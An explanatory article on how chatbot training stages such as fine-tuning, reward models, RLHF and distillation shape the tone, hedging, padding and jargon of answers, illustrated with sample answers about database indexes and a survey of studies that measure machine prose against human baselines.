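# How training shapes the tone and register of chatbot answers

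## Register, and how a chatbot learns to write

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks that write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) until the answer ends. Developers train the models in stages, which shape how they write as well as what they know. A correct explanation can still fail its reader if caveats bury the point, if it takes 300 words where 80 would do, or if it depends on terms the reader doesn't know.

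In linguistics, a register is the variety of language that suits a situation and a reader. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) defines registers as "situationally characterized text varieties" and gives news, reviews and song lyrics as typical classes. A lecture on tax law, a chat about it over lunch and a memo between two tax lawyers might all state the same rule in different registers. Registers also differ in features that researchers can count. According to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025), stories have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while contracts have few of either. The paper uses a set of scales that the linguist Douglas Biber devised in 1988. One of these runs from "informational" writing to "involved" writing, which resembles conversation and has many second-person pronouns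 and verbs like "assume" and "believe".

Tone is the attitude an answer conveys, such as warmth, flattery, caution or bluntness. Lambert's textbook on training chatbots, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives two replies to a person panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the person to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests one quick practice run and some rest. Both replies use a casual, conversational register and give nearly the same advice, but only the second is kind.

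### One question, four answers

Suppose somebody who writes simple programs, but has never studied databases, asks why a database index speeds up a search. A plain answer could run like this:

> An index is a sorted copy of one column, with the row number beside each value. To find a match, the database looks at the middle of the sorted list, rules out the half that can't contain your value, and repeats. In a table of a million rows, that takes about 20 looks, whereas without an index the database has to read every row. If your search matches most of the rows, though, the index may not help.

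The last sentence is a hedge, meaning a word or sentence that weakens or qualifies a claim. It earns its place. When a search matches most of the table, going through the index adds work, and the database often does better to read the table straight through. Whether that happens in a given case depends on the data, so "may" reports a real uncertainty. The over-hedged answer uses the same device with nothing behind it:

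> Generally speaking, an index can often help to speed up a search, although this may depend on a number of factors. An index is essentially a kind of sorted copy of a column, so the database may potentially be able to avoid reading every row. In a table of a million rows, this could perhaps reduce the work to somewhere around 20 looks, though results may vary. Every database is different, so you may wish to consult a qualified professional before making any changes.

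Halving a million rows 20 times leaves about one, so the figure of 20 doesn't need "perhaps" or "somewhere around". The vague phrase "a number of factors" replaces the one qualification this reader could use. A hedge is useful when it tells the reader where or how far a claim might fail. Otherwise it makes the sentence less confident without giving the reader anything to act on.

Padding is text that a writer could remove without costing the reader anything they need. The padded answer keeps every fact of the plain one:

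> Great question! Indexes are one of the most important concepts in the world of databases, and understanding them can make a real difference to your projects. Let's dive in! An index is a sorted copy of one column, with the row number beside each value. Think of the index at the back of a book: instead of reading every page, you look up a word and go straight to the right page. In much the same way, a database with an index doesn't have to read every row. It looks at the middle of the sorted list, rules out the half that can't contain your value, and repeats. In a table of a million rows that takes about 20 looks instead of a million. If your search matches most of the rows, though, the index may not help. In summary, an index speeds up a search by letting the database find rows without reading all of them. I hope this helps! Would you like to see an example?

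The plain answer has 82 words and this one has 168. Most of the surplus is easy to spot, but the comparison with a book is harder to judge. For a child, or anyone who got lost at "sorted copy of one column", the book might be the whole explanation, while a programmer who followed the sorted list gets the same point twice. Length alone is therefore poor evidence of padding. Real databases usually keep the sorted values in a tree, which the plain answer leaves out because a beginner doesn't need it. A programmer choosing between two kinds of index would need it, and a longer answer that described the tree would not be padded.

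The jargon answer goes wrong in the opposite direction and is about half as long as the plain one:

> An index replaces an O(n) heap scan with an O(log n) B-tree descent, so a query with a selective predicate reads only a few pages. A covering index also avoids the heap fetch. At low selectivity, following the index pointers to the heap would take longer than scanning the whole table, so the planner reverts to a sequential scan.

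Jargon here means specialist vocabulary that the intended reader does not know and the answer does not explain, so whether a word counts depends on the reader. A database engineer knows that a B-tree is the tree just mentioned and that selectivity concerns the share of rows a search matches, so for the engineer these words are exact and save time. A beginner would have to look up most of them. "Pointer tax" is worse, because looking it up would not help. It is a coined term, which is a label that the model makes up, or uses in a private sense, without defining it. Here it stands for the work of following each index entry back to its row, but even the engineer would have to guess that.

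### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, most of it from the web. That text comes in many registers. In one large English web corpus, Myntti and colleagues report roughly 695 billion tokens of wikis and information sites, 421 billion of advertising and commercial pages, 314 billion of forum discussion and 100 billion of recipes and instructions. A base model can continue text in any of these registers, and it follows whichever one the prompt seems to begin. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz. When Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, about the US president in 2006, it correctly named George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling law, plant breeders'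 rights and the calendar.

Demonstration fine-tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to answer prompts. The developer gathers prompts with example answers and continues the same next-token training on them, usually counting only the model's errors on the answers. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, describes the aim as responses "with the desired format and style". According to Lambert, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, for its 2022 model InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed; the Allen Institute for AI used about a million, mostly written by other models, for its open Tülu 3 recipe in 2024. The model learns to imitate the whole answer, token by token, so if the example answers open with "Great question!", it learns that opening along with the explanation.

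Next come preference data. The developer collects two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model marks the better one. From many thousands of these records the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

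The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can serve as a probability. Say the reward model gives the plain answer about indexes a score of 2.0 and the padded answer 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that a judge would choose the plain answer 69% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both leaves it at 69%.

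To train the reward model, the developer compares such predictions with the judges' choices. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the judge chose. If the judge chose the plain answer, the penalty is 0.37. If the judge chose the padded one, the penalty is 1.17, and training makes a larger adjustment, raising the padded answer's score and lowering the plain answer's. The formula doesn't include the judge's reason. One judge may choose the padded answer because the book comparison helped them understand the idea, and another because it looked thorough at a glance, but the data records both choices identically, along with any bias the judges share.

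Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then trains the language model to score well on the reward model. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step. Each answer normally gets a single score, so if the padded answer scores well, its greeting and summary become more likely along with the sentence about the sorted list. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty is β, a number the developer sets, times the distance between the model's word choices and those of the starting model. The starting model is normally the product of demonstration fine-tuning, so a large β preserves more of the manner of the example answers.

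Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model on the same kind of preference pairs, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair, it makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) also uses reinforcement learning, but it replaces the learned reward model with a deterministic, rule-based verifier, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents the training of a family of open models. The verifier checks the final answer to a maths problem, and for code it can run tests. The *OLMo-Detect* recipe combines two collections of maths problems with a set of prompts whose instructions a program can check. A program can count words or search for a forbidden one, but it is much harder to write a program that checks whether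 a beginner would follow the explanation. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, suspect that this kind of reward separates correctness from clarity.

The system prompt comes after training and does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It is a set of standing instructions that the developer, or an operator who builds a product on the model, places before the conversation. It may give the date, patch an unwanted behaviour or, in Lambert's example, tell the model to answer everything in the style of a pirate.

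### What the stages do to register

Current practice is messier than the textbook order above. Lambert reports that leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training. Some developers first train separate specialist models, then teach one final model to reproduce all their skills; Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. The companies that build the most complex models do not publish the full process, so an outsider who notices a habit in ChatGPT or Claude can rarely tell which stage caused it.

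Lambert prints the answers that two versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, gave when asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version fine-tuned only on demonstrations wrote four paragraphs of prose. After DPO, the answer had a numbered list of five items and lists of applications and challenges under headings, and it used many more words to give much the same information. Both versions come from the same base model, so a difference in base models can't explain the change, but a single question can only illustrate it.

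Broader studies also find that tuned models write in a narrower range of styles than base models. Milička and colleagues gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and had them continue. The base models did so, but the tuned models tended to summarise the passage, rate it or answer a question in it until the researchers told them to continue in the same style. Even then, most models drifted from involved towards informational prose, though a few kept very close to the original. In a companion paper, *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), the same group concluded that base models generally matched the human styles better. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the study had few base models and only the tuned ones needed an instruction. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues found a similar pattern that year. Tuned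 models used present participial clauses (such as "making it faster" at the end of a sentence) two to five times as often as people did, and Llama's base models imitated human text better than its tuned ones. All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may write differently.

The standard training stages give a developer no place to specify this register. A base model gets text to predict, a tuned model gets answers to copy, a reward model learns from preferred and rejected answers, and a verifier returns a pass or a fail. Nearly all of that material has a register, but it is mixed with subject matter, accuracy and length, and is not labeled separately. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published guide to reinforcement learning, says that demonstrations teach form, preferences teach taste and verifiable rewards teach judgment. That is a fair summary as long as "taste"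 means whatever the judges picked.

Developers write down the manner they want. OpenAI has a public Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for Claude, and several companies now use what Lambert calls character training to shape a model's personality and way of responding. In the version that Anthropic's Amanda Askell has described, the model generates questions relevant to a written trait, answers them, and then ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Developers also filter stock phrases such as "Certainly" out of the training text. The model therefore still learns the written description through examples and rankings, and it also learns whatever else they contain. A system prompt can name a register explicitly, but it acts on a model that already has its habits. If that model opens with "Great question!", the most likely reason is that answers with such openings were common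 among the demonstrations or won more comparisons, which can happen without anyone wanting the phrase for its own sake.

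## Measuring hedging, padding and hard-to-read prose

Anyone who wants to change how a model writes first has to find out how often it commits a given fault and how often people do. A workable procedure is to collect human texts of the same genre, count the same features in them and in the model's text, and then test whether readers understand the model's text any less well. The counts take little effort and are easy to repeat, but a high count of long nouns doesn't prove that readers had trouble understanding the text.

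### Choosing the human baseline

A useful baseline for a chatbot's prose matches it in genre, topic and rough length. A chatbot's reply about buying a house, for example, will probably have shorter sentences than a contract and longer ones than film dialogue, so comparing it with either would mostly measure genre. In a study quoted by Gruber (2026) on the blog Daring Fireball, The Economist used its own journalism as the baseline. It gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok summaries of its articles and asked them to write the articles without consulting the web. The human and machine prose together came to 1.2 million words. Because any one publication has its own quirks, The Economist also compared the machine versions with reporting by three American news organisations, including CNN.

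Because human texts also differ from one another, Milička and colleagues scaled the gap between model and human text by the usual gap between two consecutive passages of human text. Without this baseline, researchers can mistake ordinary variation for a habit of the model. The baseline also shows when a model's texts are far more alike than human texts are.

### Counting faults in the four sample answers

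The four answers about database indexes are a small test of the simplest counts. The reader is still the programmer who has never studied databases.

| Answer | Hedges per 100 words | Words this reader could lose | Unexplained terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3 | none | 0 |
| Over-hedged | 13.1 | 54% | 0 |
| Padded | 0.6 | 61% | 0 |
| Jargon | 0 | 14% | 9 |

The hedge count includes words and phrases such as "may", "perhaps", "often" and "a kind of", but not "about" or "somewhere around" before a number. The plain answer has one hedge, the "may" in its last sentence, and the over-hedged answer has eleven. The padded answer has the same single "may" as the plain one, but half as many hedges per word because it is longer. A developer who tracked only this rate could improve it by adding padding. The rate also combines hedges that express real doubt with hedges that don't, so somebody has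 to read a sample and mark each one. In the over-hedged answer, that person might keep "often" and strike out the other ten.

To measure padding, an editor cuts everything the reader can do without and divides the number of words removed by the original length. The over-hedged answer shrinks from 84 words to 39:

> An index often speeds up a search because it is a sorted copy of a column, which lets the database avoid reading every row. In a table of a million rows, the search can take about 20 comparisons.

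An editor can cut 102 of the padded answer's 168 words (61%) if they also change one "it" to "the database". If the reader needs the comparison with a book, the editor can cut only 59 words (35%). The percentage therefore means little unless the editor says who the reader is.

Researchers have tried to automate this edit. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) sets a minimal sufficient answer for each question and counts the characters a model writes beyond it. *ConCISE* (2025) doesn't need minimal answers set in advance, because a language model summarises the answer and removes words from it. But the model may misjudge what a cut loses. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) checked a model's judgments of shortened answers against a human reading of 96 answers. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.97 on whether an answer broke off early but only 0.26 on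 whether information was missing, because the model reported too many gaps. A judge with that bias would underestimate how much text a writer can safely remove, so a person should check the cuts.

Padding is common in technical answers. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares LLM answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to design chips, with the accepted answers to the same questions. The study flags 65.7% of the LLM answers as redundant, against 4.4% of the accepted ones. Typically the LLM gave the core answer, then added alternatives, overlapping points or off-topic material. Despite the extra text, 49% of the LLM answers failed to cover everything in the accepted one. Redundancy was worst for questions that asked for code or debugging help, and milder for conceptual questions.

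Counting unexplained terms also requires choosing a specific reader. For the reader chosen here, the jargon answer leaves nine terms unexplained: O( ) notation, heap, B-tree, predicate, selectivity, page, covering index, planner and sequential scan. A database engineer would know all nine, so the count for an engineer is zero. A coined term such as "pointer tax" would raise both counts by one, because neither reader would know it.

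### What readability formulas miss

Readability formulas promise a quicker measurement. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The plain answer has about 20 words per sentence and 1.33 syllables per word, which gives a grade of roughly 8. The padded answer scores as easier, between grades 5 and 6, partly because "Great question!" and "Let's dive in!" lower the average sentence length. The jargon answer and the over-hedged answer both score about 11, although our programmer could follow every word of the over-hedged one. The formula counts four syllables in "potentially" and one in "heap", but it doesn't account for whether the reader knows either word.

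Research on real texts finds the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares eight traditional formulas with human judgments, and six of them have a correlation below 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. People gave one medical summary 4.05 out of 5 for readability, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above, probably because of terms such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome". *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) shows that a formula can also fail to detect excess length. Among 12 models that reviewed scientific papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the longest reviews, averaging 516 words against 155 for human reviewers, yet its readability scores were the closest to the human ones, with a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 13.7 against 13.1.

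A language model asked to rate readability does better. In *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), language models ranked consistently among the best measures across five sets of texts, with correlations of up to 0.73. That is good enough to sort a large batch of answers, but people still need to read a sample.

### Difficult grammar in 14 models

Formulas based on word and sentence length also ignore how the words fit together. Clark and colleagues chose six features of grammar and phrasing that psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have linked to harder reading. These examples come from the models' own replies:

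| Feature | Example | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" (Kimi K2.5) | No word marks the start of the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "cushions price spikes" (Claude Opus 5) | The reader may first take the verb for a noun |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that suits a living one | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" (GPT-5.6 Terra) | The reader must work out what it means for a song to ask |
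| Long dependency, meaning a long distance between two words that belong together | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" (GPT-5.6 Luna) | "Claims" comes six words after "had" |
| Stacked nouns | "Summer park district classes" (GLM-5) | The reader must work out which nouns go together |
| Rare word sequence | "so grounded in early perceptual processing" (Kimi K2.5) | The reader has seldom met these words together |

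All six are ordinary English, and few people would find "the job you hate" hard to read. The study therefore measures how often each model uses them. Nine of the 14 models are at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Olmo 3 7B, which are small open models at different stages of training.

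The researchers collected three kinds of text. Twelve of the models held one conversation on each of ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog, for a total of 120 chats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the human user. The nine frontier models also looked for bugs in five software projects, for a total of 45 coding sessions, and explained their fixes to a simulated owner who was not an expert on the code. All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, for a total of 980. For chat and coding, the researchers analysed only the last message of each turn and removed blocks of code. Collecting all the text cost about $251, so other teams could afford to repeat the process on their own models.

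Software parsed every sentence to find the grammatical features, and a separate classifier checked possible cases of nouns used as verbs and of inanimate subjects. Long sentences have more room for long dependencies, so the researchers corrected for sentence length. They dropped sentences of more than 30 words, grouped the rest by length, and calculated what each model's average would be if its mix of sentence lengths matched Wikipedia's.

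#### The round trip through Japanese

A high count could come from the subject matter. An answer about where to keep savings may need to mention "money market funds", which is a stack of nouns however the rest is worded. To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back into English. Japanese puts the verb at the end and places a relative clause before its noun, without a word like "that", so the translation should keep most of the meaning but can't simply carry over the English sentence structure. The system has to build a new English sentence, and "the job you hate" might return as "the job that you hate". If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the content did not require it.

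The models used the difficult features more often than these paraphrases did. The researchers also repeated the procedure with Russian and with a second translation system, to check that the result didn't depend on one language or one translator. But a translator may drop a nuance or use more common phrases, and it would probably simplify some human prose too. The round trip is therefore good evidence that an easier wording existed, but weaker evidence that it had exactly the same meaning.

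#### Comparison with people

The human baseline for chat was a sample of film and television subtitles, and the baseline for coding was a sample of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Each sample had about 500,000 words. The baseline for essays was 2,934 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, all with one of the top two scores on a six-point scale.

In essays, all nine frontier models used more inanimate subjects with animate verbs and more rare word sequences than people did. The study has no human figures for either measure in chat or coding. Some of the gap in essays may arise because the human writers were teenagers, while the models were trained mostly on adult prose. Most models also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more object relatives without "that" in conversation. The human comparison there is film subtitles, which are an imperfect match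 for chat because film characters rarely explain practical subjects such as mortgages.

Comparisons between related models avoid this problem. In the Olmo family, features of hard-to-read prose became more common from the base model to the instruction-tuned version, and again in the reasoning model, Olmo Think. The base model can't hold a chat, so the comparison of all three versions uses 70 essays from each. The second increase is less certain because a technical fault meant Olmo Think ran with a different system prompt from the others. A second experiment by the same team, on length penalties, tests one possible cause.

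Newer models don't always do worse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, which covered seven measures on each of three kinds of text. Two of the seven measures are for the rare-sequence feature, one for word pairs and one for runs of three words.

The study covers only English and uses a narrow sample of ten chat topics and five Python software projects. It also didn't test readers. Earlier experiments on other sentences linked these features to difficulty, so the counts identify where a reader might struggle but don't measure whether anyone did.

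### The noun-heavy style

Tuned models also pack more information into nouns. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues measured this in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). They assembled two collections of 12,000 human texts each, ranging from podcast transcripts and fiction to academic articles. They gave six models about 500 words of each text and asked them to write the next 500 in the same style, tone and diction. They compared each continuation with what the human author had written next, which is an unusually close baseline. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained in one collection and 9,615 in the other.

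GPT-4o used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness") 2.1 times as often as the human authors, clauses beginning with "that" as the subject of a sentence 2.6 times as often, and phrases joined by "and" 1.9 times as often. But it used the passive without a named agent about half as often, so a style checker that looked for passives would have rated its prose higher than the human authors'. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. The untuned Llama models did come closer, so tuning probably introduced much of the machine style.

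The study also counted downtoners, words such as "barely" and "nearly" that are close to hedges. Both GPT-4o models used them more often than people did, while every version of Llama 3 used them less often. So a general claim that chatbots hedge too much would have been wrong for half the families tested. These models are now more than two years old, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found a similar shift towards nouns. Essays that people wrote with the help of language models had 14% more nouns, 33% more adjectives and half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone.

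*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study from the marketing agency Graphite, compared the vocabulary of 10,000 human articles with that of 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. An update measured how far each model's word use diverged from the human articles. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.052, down from 0.064 for Opus 5, while GPT-6 Astra scored 0.109, up from 0.101 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, points out that a lower score doesn't make an article more accurate or useful. Astra also used the hedge "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Opus 5.5.

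### Testing readers

Reading time is a more direct measure of how hard prose is to read. In eye-tracking studies, a camera records how long a person looks at each word, and longer times generally mean harder processing. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such recordings and used it to predict reading times for 496 news articles and for versions that GPT-5.6 Terra was prompted to write with the same facts in different words. The rewrites averaged 496 words against 511 for the originals, and their predicted reading time was slightly lower, at 115.6 seconds against 117.1. But the predicted time per word was higher, at 233.4 milliseconds against 229.9.

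The difference of 3.5 milliseconds is small compared with the predictor's average error of 15 to 16 milliseconds per word on new texts. Averaging over 496 pairs cancels much of the random error, but it would not cancel a consistent error on machine prose, and the predictor was trained only on data from people reading ordinary books, newspapers and reference texts. The pattern within the pairs may be more useful. The articles the model shortened most tended to show the largest rise in predicted time per word, and their words tended to be longer and rarer, so cutting words saves less of the reader's time than the word count suggests.

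Clark and colleagues found more rare word sequences in model text, while Cekini and colleagues found the words of the rewrites easier to predict. Both can be true because a phrase that is rare in English generally can still be easy to predict from the text before it. Clark's team checked sequences of two or three words against a reference collection, whereas Cekini's team used a small language model that also took account of the earlier text.

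A comprehension test measures whether readers understand an explanation. OneStop, one of the collections that Cekini's team used, shows the basic design: 360 people read newspaper articles paragraph by paragraph and answered a question after each one. For the database answers, a tester could ask roughly how many looks a table of a thousand rows would need, and when an index might not help. The answer to the first question is ten, which a reader can work out by repeated halving. The over-hedged answer doesn't address the second question, despite its caveats. The jargon answer covers both points, but a beginner might not be able to extract either. Readers of the padded answer should score about the same as readers of the plain one, so the tester also has to record reading time. At roughly 230 milliseconds a word, the padding adds about 20 seconds.

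Each reader should see only one version, since the first would teach them the answers for the next. Another group should answer the questions without reading anything, to show how much people already knew. The tester should recruit the answer's intended readers, because database engineers would easily understand the jargon answer.

Asking people which text they prefer is cheaper but can mislead. The raters in *When LLMs Over-Answer* judged the model answers, despite their redundancy, more readable than the accepted ones. Readers may enjoy a smooth paragraph but learn little from it, or dislike one they understood perfectly.

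### Worse prose or tired readers

That last possibility is at the centre of a dispute about recent models. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee suggested that chatbot prose is no worse than before, and that readers are just tired of it. If that is right, developers could spend months simplifying sentences that readers already understand.

AI-generated prose is common online, and it is repetitive. Graphite ran detection tools on a sample of web articles and classified about half of the new ones as mainly AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The phrase "one of the most" appears 2,787 times in the machine texts that *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) examines and 870 times in its large human collection. Few readers would mind the phrase in a single answer, but a daily user may see it hundreds of times.

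An experiment with expert readers gives the fatigue view its best support. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 language-technology researchers to compare passages from papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved, without saying which was which. On average, the readers found the machine versions clearer and more exciting. Yet the five who gave interviews afterwards were generally negative about machine writing, and their guesses about which passages came from a model had limited accuracy. Some dislike of machine writing is evidently a reaction to its source more than to its sentences. However, GPT-3.5 is a very old model and was polishing human text, so the result doesn't show that experts would rate prose that current models write from scratch as highly.

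Fatigue can't explain the differences Clark and colleagues reported, because software did the counting. Those counts don't show a decline over time either, since the study includes no frontier models from 2024 or 2025. In Graphite's longer series, word choice moved closer to human writing between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 5, but further from it between GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios, the share of new web articles written by AI has been flat since early 2025, which makes a recent surge in fatigue harder to explain, though people's total exposure has kept growing. Fatigue probably accounts for some of the dislike, but it is no reason to dismiss complaints that an explanation was hard to follow.

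Familiarity might even help comprehension. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says the compressed English of coding agents is hard for newcomers, but people who get used to it can understand it immediately. A heavy user could therefore understand more of a reply than a beginner but like it less, and a single satisfaction score would not separate the two effects.

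A comprehension test with both heavy chatbot users and people who rarely read machine text could show whether the prose is hard to read or readers are tired of it. If the prose is hard, the infrequent readers should take longer to read it than matched human text, or answer fewer questions about it correctly. If the problem is fatigue, they should do equally well with both, and only the heavy users should rate the machine text lower.

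To test whether prose has become harder to read or readers have merely tired of it, a developer could also pair correct answers from 2024 with new answers to the same questions and show both to today's readers without naming the models. If the prose is harder, readers should understand the old answers better. If readers are tired, they should understand the old answers no better and rate them lower than similar readers did in 2024. The developer could also edit the new answers in two ways, replacing the stock phrases in one version and simplifying the grammar in the other. If readers are tired, the first edit should raise ratings without changing comprehension. If the prose is harder, the second should improve comprehension even among people who have never used a chatbot.

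## Choosing the example answers a model imitates

If a model praises too many questions or ends too many answers with a summary, its developer should first check the example answers used in demonstration fine-tuning.

### Why style changes faster than knowledge

Demonstration fine-tuning, like reward-model training, uses the negative logarithm of a probability as its penalty. Here it is the probability the model gave to each token of the example answer. Suppose one example is the padded answer about database indexes. The base model might give "Great" a 1% chance of being the first word, for a penalty of 4.6. After "An index is a", it might give "sorted" a 30% chance, for a penalty of 1.2, because its training text already covered databases. The greeting's probability has more room to rise, and the greeting also recurs across examples. If 600 of 1,000 examples open with "Great question!",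 training reinforces the phrase 600 times, while perhaps one example explains an index. A small set of examples can therefore determine a model's style while adding very little to its knowledge.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared the tuned and base versions of Llama 2 7B. They had the tuned version answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base version the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned version had chosen next. That token was the base version's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were often the start of a greeting ("Thank", "Great"), a disclaimer ("However") or a closing reminder ("Remember"). Words that carried the facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were mostly the base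 version's first choice.

These percentages understate the effect on the prose, because the base model always continued from the tuned model's words. Once an answer contains "However", almost any model will write a caveat, so one altered token can add a whole sentence, the rest of which counts as unchanged.

Lin and colleagues also got base models to write like assistants without further training, by placing a system prompt and three example answers before each question. The examples restated the question in an engaging way, listed points where that suited the question, and closed with a summary. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 out of 5 in ratings by OpenAI's models, while Mistral's own tuned version averaged 4.44. The base version of Llama 2 7B, a weaker model, scored slightly lower than its tuned version. The base version's answers averaged 87 words after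 plain examples and 200 after examples in this style, though the system prompt may account for some of the increase.

### What a small set of examples can teach

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format to use. To test this, they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 answers themselves. They aimed for a consistent style, for example by dropping Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and often beginning their own answers by acknowledging the question.

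Crowd workers compared the resulting model with others on 300 prompts. They rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. In side experiments on a smaller model, removing the quality and style filters lowered the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to 16 times as many filtered examples did not improve it. Adding just 30 example conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45.2% to 76.1%. A few dozen careless examples could presumably make replies worse by a similar amount.

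But crowd preferences don't show that answers are correct. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares models tuned on the LIMA examples with models tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school maths problems. The models tuned on task examples were much more accurate. Yet in head-to-head comparisons on the maths problems, the model with the LIMA style won more often, despite many wrong answers. Fine-tuning can teach more than style if the examples concentrate on one skill, but a judge who looks only at the prose may not notice the gain in accuracy.

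Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found the same gap in models that copied ChatGPT. They fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt to get a rough upper limit for each measure.

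| Measure | Before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

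Most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But general conversations taught the 13-billion-parameter model to sound as confident as ChatGPT without giving it the knowledge to justify that tone. Its accuracy on a test of factual questions fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The researchers suspect that conversational training examples fit such tests poorly, which may explain part of the fall. When they used about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of the same kind, accuracy rose to 27%.

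### How register passes from one model to the next

Developers now often use distillation, in which an existing model, the teacher, writes the example answers for a new one, the student. The student can learn real skills this way, and it also picks up the teacher's register.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to identify which model had written an answer. After they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). They also fine-tuned two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time, although they differed only in which model's answers they were trained on.

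Stock openings help make a model recognisable. ChatGPT often used "certainly", while Claude often began with phrases like "according to the text". A classifier given only the first token of an answer could identify which of five chatbots wrote it about half the time. But a resemblance between two finished chatbots doesn't prove that one learned from the other, because habits can have other causes. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that even the order of the training data affects a model's output.

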